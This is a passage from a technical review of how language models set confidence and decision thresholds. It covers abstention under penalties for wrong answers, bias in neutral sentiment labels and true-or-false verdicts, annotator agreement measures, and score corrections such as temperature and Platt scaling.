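Wang and colleagues told models the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, and left them to work out how confident they should be before answering. That threshold is λ/(1 + λ), which rises from 9% at a penalty of 0.1 to 91% at 10 and 99% at 100. Ten models answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and two easier tests, stating their confidence with each answer. Neither the abstention rate nor stated confidence changed much with the penalty. Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

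The researchers measured policy consistency, the share of decisions that agree with the formula given the model's stated confidence. They also divided the average points per question by 1 + λ to get a score that can be compared across penalties. They then applied the formula afterward, counting an answer only if its stated confidence reached the required level. The table gives averages on HLE over penalties of 10 or more for six of the models.

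| | Mean stated confidence | Policy consistency | Score from own decisions | Score with the formula applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

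A model can act consistently with its stated confidence and still judge poorly when to answer. Qwen3-Next is fairly consistent because its stated confidence is often high enough to justify answering even at a penalty of 10, but only about 12% of its answers were right. GPT-5-nano is inconsistent because its stated confidence is much lower and it answers anyway.

Applying the formula improved the scores of all ten models, by up to 0.685. But every corrected score at these penalties is below 0, the score of a model that always abstains. Averaged over all penalties, only Gemini-3-Flash's corrected score is above 0, at 0.005. Under the formula, a model that stated 50% confidence on every question would also score 0 at penalties of 10 or more. The improvement therefore shows that these models should have abstained far more often, but it doesn't show that their stated confidence helped identify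 which answers to keep.

At high penalties, a score of zero is hard to beat. Even a model that got every question right would score only 1/11, or 0.09, at a penalty of 10, and 0.01 at a penalty of 100. A more informative measure is how well confidence ranks the answers. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy as they discarded more and more of the least confident answers, then averaged it over all cut-offs. If confidence were uninformative, this average would equal overall accuracy. For Gemini-3-Flash the average was 53%, compared with an overall accuracy of about 39%, so its confidence was informative. For GPT-4.1-mini it was 5%, no better than its overall accuracy of about 7%.

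On GPQA Diamond, where the models were more accurate, three corrected scores were slightly above 0 even at high penalties. On GSM8K, however, the correction lowered GPT-5-nano's average score across all penalties from 0.434 to 0.425, because the model's stated confidence of 81% was well below its accuracy of about 97%.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's decisions may follow some internal probability more closely than they follow its stated confidence. This is plausible, since Kumaran and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two measures. Such a gap would explain low policy consistency but not the flat abstention rates, because a model that took the penalty into account should abstain more often at a penalty of 100 than at 0.1, whichever kind of confidence it used. However, the HLE results rest on only 128 questions per penalty, too few to rule out small changes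 in abstention.

The prompts probably explain part of the difference in how often models abstained. The penalty prompt asked for the model's "best answer", whereas Kumaran and colleagues advised models to be safe rather than sorry. Most of the models Wang and colleagues tested behaved like Llama 3.1 70B, which Kumaran and colleagues left out.

### Bets, searches and challenged answers

A model can act on low confidence in ways other than abstaining. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested three of these on seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

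In the first test, models stated how likely various future events were and then bet up to $100 on them at the odds of a prediction market. The right side of a bet depends on the price. If a model thinks an event is 70% likely and the market says 80%, "no" is underpriced and the model should bet on it. With the logarithmic utility function that the researchers used in some trials, the best bet is

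(0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 12.5% of the capital

The models bet on the right side, given their stated beliefs, at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. When the bet was on a fair coin, all but one model picked the right side every time, so most models could calculate which side to take.

However, a reasonable forecaster might change its mind after seeing the market price. A model that raised its estimate from 70% to 85% after seeing a market price of 80% would be right to bet on "yes", but Pal and colleagues would count the bet as inconsistent. They did instruct the models to bet in line with their own beliefs, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

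In the second test, which is closer to abstention, models answered trivia questions and could call a search tool that always returned the correct answer. They were told to use it only when unsure. The researchers checked only whether models searched less often as their confidence rose, without assuming any particular threshold. Most did, but the correlation was moderate, and for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small it was close to zero with some measures of confidence.

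In the third test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most likely to defend confident answers and give up uncertain ones, while the two Gemini models did no better than much smaller open models. Across all three tests, consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with accuracy but only 0.17 with calibration. A developer who improves a model's calibration therefore can't assume that the model will act more consistently with its confidence.

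None of these tests varied the penalty for a mistake. Like Phase 2 of the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, they support only the conclusion that models' actions tend to follow their confidence loosely.

### Warning a model about one of the answers

Servajean and Servajean varied the stakes by warning models that one of two answers was risky, and GPT-5 responded most strongly. When models had to judge whether a sentence came from speech or writing, GPT-5's decision threshold (c) was −1.21 or 1.00 depending on which answer the warning named, a difference of 2.2 standard deviations. The difference was 0.66 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and about 0.4 for Mistral Medium, whose threshold did not clearly shift under one of the two warnings.

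GPT-5 reasoned before answering and DeepSeek ran without its thinking mode, which may account for some of the difference. The task was also less demanding than responding to a penalty. The models had to choose one of two answers and could not abstain, and the prompt changed which answer was risky but never how risky it was. A model can pass this test by choosing the answer named in the warning less often, but to respond correctly to a penalty of 10 rather than 1, it has to change its choices by the right amount. The models also did not rate their confidence in these trials, unlike in the meta-d′ experiments by the same researchers, so the results do not show whether GPT-5 changed its answers mainly where it was unsure.

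### Questions that have no answer

A model should also abstain when a question has no correct answer, however much it knows. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in 2025, tests this with 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, so that a model can't do well by declining everything. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lists six reasons why its questions may be unanswerable:

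- the question leaves out necessary information
- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer is a matter of opinion
- the question has several possible meanings
- the answer has changed since the model's training

The benchmark's main finding, published in 2025, is that reasoning LLMs fail on unanswerable questions. This may not hold for current frontier models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) pairs unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar difficulty, and reports that training that favors efficient reasoning made models more likely to abstain. In the steering experiments with small talk, unsteered models abstained on 0% to 44% of the subjective, ambiguous and fast-changing questions.

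These failures need not come from a misplaced threshold. A model that overlooks a false premise may be highly confident in its answer, and a stricter threshold would not stop it from answering. Abstentions in Phase 2 of the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues are also harder to interpret. The prompt suggested that some questions had no correct option, so the model may sometimes have abstained because it judged that none of the options was correct, rather than because it doubted its own knowledge.

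### Can both results be true?

Models may abstain more often as their confidence falls and adjust their threshold when the prompt states one, but not work out a threshold from a penalty. This would explain why abstentions followed confidence in Phase 2, why GPT-4o's threshold moved in Phase 4 when the prompt stated a required level of confidence, and why Wang and colleagues found that the abstention rate stayed flat as the penalty rose. A fixed threshold would explain the Phase 2 result and Wang and colleagues' finding, but not the Phase 4 result.

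*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) provides the most direct test, on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 short trivia questions under the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with the threshold stated in the prompt. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires.

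Even with abstention at 91%, the models could have answered more often. When they had to answer, they were right on 35% to 61% of the questions, so a model that could identify those questions would have answered many of them at a threshold of 50%.

In a further test by Moon, the small models could not apply the scoring rule even when they were told how likely their answer was to be correct. The prompt showed the model's own answer, the probability that it was correct and the scoring rule, and the model had only to choose between giving the answer and abstaining. With a stated probability of 70%, for example, it should answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. The average score was 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. A model that abstained gradually more often as the threshold rose would also score well below 1, but Moon's example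 of such a response scores 0.22.

On average, the models were only 6 percentage points more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. For models of this size, then, the stakes and stated confidence had little influence on abstention, while the wording of the reply format had a large influence.

Larger models do better on the first count. According to Moon, the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four still scored worse than a model that always abstains. Moon also reports that in a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, though the increase was smaller than it should have been. The models in Wu's study made better choices when the researchers split the task into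 answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score, which suggests that the models struggle partly with combining the steps. The rise in refusals conflicts with the flat rates that Wang and colleagues found. The form of the incentive may also matter. In I-CALM, another study of payoff prompts, models responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors.

Large models generally shift their thresholds in the right direction but too little, at least when the prompt states the required confidence. It is unclear whether they respond less to a penalty than to the equivalent threshold, because the studies differ in their models, questions and prompts.

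An experiment that could settle this would give the same models the same questions under two wordings of one rule. One wording would tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident. The other would say that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 9 and abstaining earns 0, which implies the same threshold of 90%. The researchers would repeat this at thresholds of 50% and 75%, with penalties of 1 and 3. They would also measure confidence beforehand, without an option to abstain, and then fit

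log-odds of abstaining = a − b × confidence + g × required confidence

If a model follows the rule, b and g are large and equal, and a is close to 0. Such a model would answer a question at 85% confidence under the first two penalties and skip it under the third. If a model's decisions depend on its confidence but not on the stakes, b is positive and g is zero, so it makes the same decision under all three penalties. If g is positive under the first wording and zero under the second, the model can apply a threshold but does not derive one from a penalty. If g is positive and b is zero, the model abstains more as the stakes rise, but not specifically on the questions it is least sure about.

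A further condition that supplies the probabilities, as Moon does, would show whether a model that fails can apply the rule at all. The reply format would have to stay the same across conditions. The prompt should also produce abstention rates well away from 0% and 100%, because if a model answers or skips nearly every question, there are too few decisions of the other kind to estimate either effect.

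## How models judge neutral texts and partly true claims

Choosing among three labels on one scale takes two thresholds. A sentiment classifier labels a text negative if its evidence score is below the lower threshold, positive if it is above the upper one, and neutral in between. Graded fact-checking verdicts work much the same way, with "partly true" between "false" and "true". A misplaced threshold harms items with the middle label most, because they have a threshold on either side.

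### Two thresholds on one sentiment scale

In an invented test, a third of the texts are negative, a third neutral and a third positive. The evidence scores of each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the means are −2, 0 and 2 respectively. One model labels a text neutral when its score is between −1 and 1. Another model produces the same scores but labels a text neutral only when its score is between −1 and −0.5. The table gives the percentage of each class that receives each label.

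| | Wide band: "negative" | Wide band: "neutral" | Wide band: "positive" | Narrow band: "negative" | Narrow band: "neutral" | Narrow band: "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative texts | 84.1 | 15.7 | 0.1 | 84.1 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Neutral texts | 15.9 | 68.3 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 15.0 | 69.1 |
| Positive texts | 0.1 | 15.7 | 84.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 99.4 |

Both models rank the texts identically. A positive text scores above a neutral one 92% of the time and above a negative one 99.8% of the time, but the narrow band lowers accuracy from 79% to 66%. Accuracy drops only on neutral texts, most of which are now labeled positive, and it rises on positive texts.

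Leaving neutral texts out of the test reverses the comparison and favours the model with the worse thresholds. Accuracy on the clearly positive and negative texts is 84% with the wide band and 92% with the narrow one, because the narrow band leads the model to label fewer of them neutral.

The best band also depends on how common neutral texts are. If they make up 60% of the test and the other two classes 20% each, the thresholds that maximise accuracy move outwards from ±1 to ±(1 + ln(3)/2), or about ±1.55.

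### Turkish product reviews

On Turkish product reviews, several open models behave like the narrow-band model. In *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) collected 6,381 reviews from shopping sites, which two annotators labelled negative, neutral or positive. After cleaning, the test set had 1,274 reviews, 288 of them neutral. Six language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters labelled the test reviews, using the same prompt and no examples. The researchers compared these models with BERTurk, a much smaller Turkish model that they fine-tuned on the remaining 80% of the reviews.

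| | BERTurk | Qwen3 32B | Magibu 11B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all reviews | 83.7% | 77.3% | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Accuracy without the neutral reviews | 90.4% | 90.8% | 90.9% | 86.8% |
| Neutral reviews called neutral | 60.8% | 31.2% | about 9% | 16.0% |

Llama labeled 70.1% of the neutral reviews positive, and Magibu, a model built for Turkish, labeled 60.8% positive. By subtraction, Llama labeled about 14% of them negative and Magibu about 30%. Llama's split is close to that of the narrow band in the example, where the upper threshold is far too low. Magibu mislabeled neutral reviews in both directions and labeled only 3.5% of the test set neutral.

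The whole gap between BERTurk and Qwen3 comes from the neutral reviews. Based on the published figures, Qwen3 labelled about 895 of the 986 clear reviews correctly and BERTurk about 891, but Qwen3 got 90 of the neutral reviews right and BERTurk 175.

Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that the prompted models distinguish positive from negative well but are weak at the boundaries of the neutral class. However, their analysis without neutral reviews still counts the answer "neutral" as an error. About 89 of BERTurk's 95 errors on clear reviews were "neutral" answers, and when it answered "positive" or "negative", it was right 99.3% of the time. Llama confused positive and negative in roughly 100 clear reviews, compared with six for BERTurk. A low threshold for "positive" could explain some of those errors, but Llama's 10% error rate on clear texts is about three times that of the narrow-band model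 in the example, so Llama probably also discriminates less well.

The researchers recorded only the labels the models printed, so nobody can calculate how well the models' scores ranked the reviews. They also removed numbers and very common words before splitting the data. If the prompted models received these stripped texts, small words that mark a review as lukewarm may have been missing, which could explain part of the problem.

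### The same judgment in stronger models

We can examine the threshold more closely in financial news because the published confusion matrices are complete. Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), in *Reasoning or Overthinking*, tested three OpenAI models, all now old, on 4,845 sentences. Five to eight people with financial knowledge had labelled each sentence by its likely effect on the share price, and 59% of the sentences were neutral. The models either answered directly or wrote out reasoning first.

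Treating "positive" as the "yes" answer and comparing only positive with neutral sentences gives a d′ and a c for each setting:

| | Positive sentences called positive | Neutral sentences called positive | d′ | c | Accuracy without neutral sentences | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 80% | 20% | 1.70 | −0.01 | 84.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 85% | 24% | 1.75 | −0.18 | 87.2% | 76.5% |
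| GPT-4.1, short reasoning | 90% | 36% | 1.68 | −0.47 | 90.4% | 67.2% |
| o3-mini, direct | 95% | 43% | 1.83 | −0.73 | 94.6% | 67.4% |

o3-mini beats GPT-4o by 10 points on clear sentences but loses by 10 when neutral sentences are included. Its d′ is slightly higher than GPT-4o's, so the loss comes from a lower threshold for "positive". Vamvourellis and Mehta attribute the poorer results of reasoning to "overthinking", and o3-mini does reason internally even when the prompt asks for a direct answer. For GPT-4.1, however, reasoning barely changed d′ and moved the threshold, c, by 0.29. In these data, reasoning mainly made the models more willing to label sentences positive. For example, o3-mini took a neutral sentence about a company's presence in a few American towns as a sign of growth. These values of d′ assume equal spreads and rest on one pair of rates per setting, so small differences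 between them mean little.

The wording of the prompt can also shift the neutral band. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT model recognised between 28% and 74% of the neutral tweets in a German set, depending on the prompt. The highest figure came from a prompt with a few labelled examples. With that prompt, the model recognised fewer of the negative tweets (82% against 91%) and fewer of the positive ones (60% against 78%) than with the prompt that did worst on neutral tweets, which is what a wider neutral band would produce. In *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025), GPT-4o-mini often classified plain announcements of research papers as strongly positive when the prompt did not define the categories.

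Current frontier models do well on a recent test of Nepali sentiment, but the test leaves out many of the hard cases. For *NEPSEE*, Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026) had two people label 5,614 sentences from the tweets of Nepali politicians and journalists. They removed 1,704 sentences on which the two disagreed about polarity, mostly because one had said "neutral" and the other had not. Claude Opus 5.5 and two Gemini models reached a macro-F1 of 0.88 to 0.90 without training examples. (F1 combines the share of a class that a model finds with the share of its labels for that class that are right, and macro-F1 averages this over the classes.) Claude gave a label of the opposite polarity in only 0.4% of cases. But the researchers note that, because of the removed sentences, the benchmark does not test the line between neutral and positive well.

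Scores are much lower in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of only 57% to 62% for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on three-way sentiment classification. Adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-5's score by five points but barely changed Gemini's. Either a moved threshold or a better grasp of the task could explain this pattern, and an overall score is not enough to distinguish them.

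### Models that say "neutral" too often

Not every model leans towards "positive". In *Approaches to Analysing Historical Newspapers Using LLMs* (2026), a model named GaMS labelled too many mentions "negative" and missed many positive ones. It handled neutral mentions best.

When labelling Bengali text, language models favoured the labels they were told to use when unsure. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label more than 58,000 social media comments. The researchers instructed the models to choose "Neutral" if the sentiment was unclear and "No" if they could not tell whether a comment was hateful or sarcastic. The models labelled about 80% of the comments neutral, which does not prove a bias on its own, since many comments may be neutral. However, they marked 1.85% of comments as hateful, compared with 9.2% in the human-calibrated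 reference.

Pramanik and colleagues blame the fallback instruction, which is plausible because it tells a model to choose one particular label when in doubt. But they did not test the same comments without the instruction, so missing evidence could also have contributed, since Bengali slang and sarcasm are hard to interpret.

A model that answers "neutral" too often can also score well when most of the texts are neutral. In the corpus used in *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model* (2026), 84.1% of human ratings of literary sentences were close to neutral. A predictor that always answered "neutral" therefore had the lowest average error of all the systems tested, although it identified no emotional passages. The researchers had to score the non-neutral sentences separately to see that their trained models outperformed the language model that had supplied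 the training labels.

### Leaning towards "true" or "false"

Evaluations of truth judgments should also report error rates separately for true and false claims. A fact-checker that is right about 95% of false claims but only 45% of true ones has the same average, 70%, as one that is right about 70% of each. A neutral threshold would raise the first checker's average to about 78% but would not help the second, which already favors neither answer.

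Psychologists use this approach to study why people fall for misinformation. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the ability to tell true from false, a general readiness to judge information true, and "myside bias", a tendency to accept claims that fit one's own views. Myside bias amounts to using different thresholds for different claims, so averaging over all topics can hide it.

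GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards "false" in a recent test. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), the model scored each claim from 0 to 1 for how misleading it was. The researchers checked the scores against verdicts from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, on 1,958 false or mostly false claims and 201 true or mostly true ones. With a cutoff of 0.86, the model wrongly cleared 7.7% of the false claims and wrongly flagged 47.8% of the true ones. If "false" is treated as the "yes" answer, this gives a d′ of 1.48 and a c of −0.69.

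Even true claims scored 0.73 on average, so the scale is shifted towards "misleading". A cutoff other than 0.86 gave a far better balance, wrongly clearing 9.2% of the false claims and wrongly flagging 34.3% of the true ones. The study gives this cutoff as 0.742, which must be a mistake if both results use the same scores, because lowering the cutoff can only add flags. The study also reports a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.625 between the scores of true and false claims. This is the largest difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate that any cutoff can give, so the best cutoff would be right about 81% of the time on average over the two classes, compared with 72% for the cutoff of 0.86.

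Accuracy alone would not have shown this. At a cutoff of 0.86, the model classifies 88.6% of the claims correctly, less than the 90.7% it would get right by calling every claim false.

Older models could lean the other way. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which ChatGPT was more accurate on true claims than on false ones. The studies also used different claims and prompts, so it is unclear whether models have changed direction.

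A test that contains only false claims cannot show whether a model leans toward accepting or rejecting claims. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard put ten false claims from the news to 11 chatbots in January 2026. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. This rate is a useful measure of harm, but a chatbot that rejected every claim, including true ones, would get a perfect score.

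### Partly true claims and withheld verdicts

A partly true claim has no correct answer on a true-or-false test until someone decides whether to count it as true or false. Saju and colleagues collected 61,514 claims in 30 languages and reduced the fact-checkers' verdicts to five grades. They counted both "mostly false" and "partly false or misleading" claims as false. GPT-3.5's odds of a correct verdict on partly false claims were about half its odds on plainly false ones. The model could have judged the partly false claims poorly, or it may have used a looser standard for "true" than the researchers did.

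The five models in the study, all from 2024 or earlier, could also answer "no verdict". The published accuracy figures can only refer to the claims that received a verdict, because GPT-4o gave one on just 57% of them. Multiplying accuracy by coverage shows what happened to all the claims:

| | No verdict | Accuracy when giving a verdict | Right, share of all claims | Wrong, share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
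| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 73.3% | 41.8% | 15.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 63.8% | 57.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 54.6% | 40.6% | 33.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 53.4% | 33.8% | 29.5% |

GPT-4o is the most accurate on the claims it labels, but it labels fewer claims correctly than Llama 3.1 8B because it withholds more verdicts. Whether it is the better fact-checker depends on how much worse an error is than a missing verdict. Mixtral withholds nearly as many verdicts as GPT-4o but is still close to chance on the rest, so withholding them does little to remove errors.

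How often a model withholds a verdict depends on the setting. GPT-3.5 did so on 16.6% of these claims, but on only 1% to 8% of the claims in an earlier test described in *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025). Chatbots rarely decline to answer ordinary questions. The Decoder reported that by August 2025 the leading chatbots answered every prompt in NewsGuard's audit, with error rates from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's model. In a study summarised in BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, five chatbots declined only two of 250 health questions and answered the rest with few caveats. An explicit "no verdict" option evidently affects how often models decline, although the newer systems also differ from the older ones in knowledge and in access to web search.

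### Full Fact's daily questions

A single test cannot show whether a verdict is stable, so the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Full Fact published the first report on the results, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in October 2026.

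Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. The recurring faults were in partly correct answers, which presented outdated figures or policies as current, or stated rules from one of the UK's nations as if they applied in all four. In these cases the chatbot expressed more certainty than its evidence allowed, but showed no general bias towards "true" or "false".

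In a few cases the answers also changed over time, and one chatbot abandoned a coherent answer. Even a small daily error rate can produce such changes. If a chatbot has a 1% chance of answering a question wrongly each day, independently of other days, it has about a 50% chance of at least one wrong answer in 70 days. The changes may therefore come from random sampling near a threshold, but new search results or an unannounced model update would produce the same pattern. Repeating a question several times on one day would help distinguish these causes.

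The benchmark has only 22 questions, so it is better for identifying kinds of failure than for estimating how common they are. The companies also objected to how Full Fact ran an earlier trial in 2026, in which chatbots made dozens of major errors about false claims. Google said the trial had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and that Gemini "consistently debunked" the claims when Google retested it on the Gemini website.

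### Missing evidence or disagreement about the label

An uncertain score can mean that the model lacks evidence or that competent people would disagree about the label. One way to tell which is to give the model more evidence. If its errors then disappear while the human labels stay the same, the model lacked evidence.

Translation provides such a test. In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) measured how well Jev, a commercial model that returns a label and a probability, judged sentiment and emotion in Indonesian regional languages. Replacing the sentences with their Indonesian versions and keeping the same labels raised accuracy by up to 37.2 percentage points. People could evidently label these sentences, but Jev was too weak in some of the languages to do so accurately. Its average calibration error was no worse in the regional languages than in Indonesian,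 but its confidence scores were worse at distinguishing correct answers from errors.

Political claims often need outside evidence too. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) asked models to place thousands of claims on PolitiFact's graded scale, with an added option for "not enough information". Without sources, the models had a macro-F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Random guessing among PolitiFact's six grades would give at most about 0.17. Reasoning added 0.06 on average, and web search helped more. But macro-F1 penalizes confusing "true" with "mostly true" as much as confusing "true" with "false", so some of the low scores may reflect small differences in where models and fact-checkers draw the lines between grades.

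More evidence does not settle a disagreement about what a label means. When Llama 3.3 70B checked claims against tables of figures for *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), it often called a claim false because a number had been rounded. The model already had the exact number. The researchers wanted to accept rounded numbers, so they changed the prompt to say so. An auditor who needs exact figures might have preferred the original verdicts.

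Sentiment labels depend on similar choices. In one of the Turkish reviews labelled neutral, the reviewer describes the quality as middling and advises buyers to order a larger size because the item is tight. Another annotator could reasonably label it negative. In the financial data, annotators usually labelled even a 1% rise in sales as positive, while models that reasoned at length sometimes labelled it neutral because such a small gain might not matter. Vamvourellis and Mehta describe that reasoning as economically sound. The correct threshold in such cases is a labelling convention, which a model can learn only from instructions or examples.

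### Measuring disagreement and using it in scores

The two Nepali annotators mostly agreed on the direction of sentiment but set different thresholds for calling a sentence neutral. On the 4,943 sentences that both labeled for sentiment, one used "neutral" 29.5% of the time and the other 45.0%. Of the 1,934 sentences that the first annotator called positive, the second called 47% neutral. They chose opposite polarities only 2.4% of the time.

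Cohen's κ measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. With three classes, the Nepali annotators agreed on 65.5% of sentences (p_o), and the published κ of 0.465 implies a chance agreement (p_e) of about 35.5%.

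The correction for chance matters most when one label dominates. If two models each mark a random 2% of comments as sarcastic, they agree on 96% of the comments but have a κ of 0. Pramanik and colleagues found a similar result for sarcasm in Bengali, where the models' agreement came almost entirely from answering "No" and a version of κ for several annotators was about −0.001.

Ordinary κ counts every disagreement equally. On a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive, the Nepali annotators had a κ of only 0.289, although 95.6% of their labels were at most one step apart. Krippendorff's α can take distance into account:

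α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The version of Krippendorff's alpha for ordered labels gives more weight to disagreements between labels that are further apart. It was 0.625 for the Nepali data, just below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for tentative conclusions. Agreement for each pair of labels is even more informative about thresholds. In the financial data, it was 98.7% between positive and negative, 94.2% between negative and neutral, and only 75.2% between positive and neutral, where the models also made most of their errors.

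Many benchmarks remove disputed items, which makes the labels cleaner but the test easier. Vamvourellis and Mehta instead reported results by level of agreement. GPT-4o's macro-F1 was 0.895 on sentences with unanimous labels and 0.561 where only 50% to 65% of annotators agreed. The lower score doesn't mean the model misread nearly half of those sentences, since many annotators also disagreed with the official label. Similarly, a model that perfectly copied one Nepali annotator would be only 65.5% accurate when measured against the other's labels.

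Another option is to accept more than one label. When the Nepali annotators agreed on polarity but not on strength, Baral and colleagues counted either label as correct. Claude Opus 5.5 had a macro-F1 of 0.838 under this rule and 0.750 on the sentences with a single agreed label. The researchers recommend reporting both scores, because accepting two labels also makes those sentences easier to get right.

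If a model gives probabilities, the scoring can use all the annotators' votes. Suppose six of eight people call a text neutral and two call it positive. Scored against the majority label, a model that gives "neutral" a probability of 100% has a perfect Brier score of 0, and one that gives it 75% has a worse score of 0.0625. Scored against each of the eight votes, the first model averages 0.25 and the second averages a better 0.1875. The model whose probabilities match the annotators' disagreement therefore scores better only when the individual votes are used. Baral and colleagues used the same idea in training, giving each of two disputed labels a target of 0.5.

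Researchers can also use individual annotators' labels to test for threshold bias when no single threshold is correct. They can find the threshold that best reproduces each annotator's labels and compare the model's own threshold with those. Suppose two annotators' labels put the threshold between neutral and positive at 0.5 and 1.2 on the model's scale. A model with a threshold of 0.8 falls between the two annotators, so calling it biased would only mean preferring one annotator to the other. A model with a threshold of −0.5 labels texts positive too readily by either annotator's standard.

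## Can correcting the scores repair the classifications?

The simplest way to fix a misplaced threshold is to transform the model's scores without changing the model. This can improve the classifications only if it moves the threshold or changes the order of the items. The table shows how four standard corrections change the logit margin m of a yes-or-no question. An analyst fits each correction's parameters (T, τ, or a and b) or its curve on a calibration set.

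| Correction | Corrected margin | Verdicts at 50% | Ranking of the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | m / T | Never change | Stays the same |
| Bias-only correction | m − τ | Change for margins between 0 and τ | Stays the same |
| Platt scaling | a × m + b | Change for margins between 0 and −b/a | Stays the same if a is positive |
| Isotonic regression | Any rising step curve | Can change | Stays the same, apart from new ties |

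### Temperature, Platt and isotonic scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number T. Unlike the sampling temperature, it doesn't affect the text that the model generates. With two classes, a margin of 3 between the logits means a probability of 95%, and setting T = 2 reduces the margin to 1.5 and the probability to 82%. The item then fails a rule that requires 90% confidence, but its margin is still positive, so it is still classified as "yes" at a 50% threshold. The invented model that overstated every log-odds by 3 would therefore stay at 65% accuracy whatever T is, while subtracting 3 would restore the full 84%.

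With three or more classes, temperature scaling still leaves every item's top label unchanged, but it can change which of two items has the higher confidence. The table gives the top label's probability for two items.

| Logits | T = 1 | T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, −20) | 88.1% | 99.97% |
| (2.3, 0, 0) | 83.3% | 99.98% |

At T = 1 the second item has lower confidence because two competing labels share the remaining probability. At T = 0.25 the gap between the top two labels matters more than the number of competing labels, and that gap is larger for the second item, so its confidence is higher. If a model may answer only one of these two questions, the temperature determines which one it answers.

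Platt scaling multiplies the margin m by a and adds b, so the corrected probability is 50% where m = −b/a. On the logic task where a bias-only correction raised a small model from 50% to 81%, Villuri and colleagues found that Platt scaling did no better. This is expected, because Platt scaling with a positive a also only sets one threshold on the same ranking. The extra parameter, a, helps when people use the probabilities themselves.

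Isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls, without assuming a particular formula. It sorts the labelled items by score, assigns 1 to each positive and 0 to each negative, and averages neighbouring values wherever a higher score has a lower value. For example, the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Such a curve can correct a model that is overconfident only at the top of its scale, which a straight line cannot. But the curve in this example gives high scores a probability of 100% based on only two items, so isotonic regression needs many more labels than Platt scaling.

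### Removing a preference for certain label words

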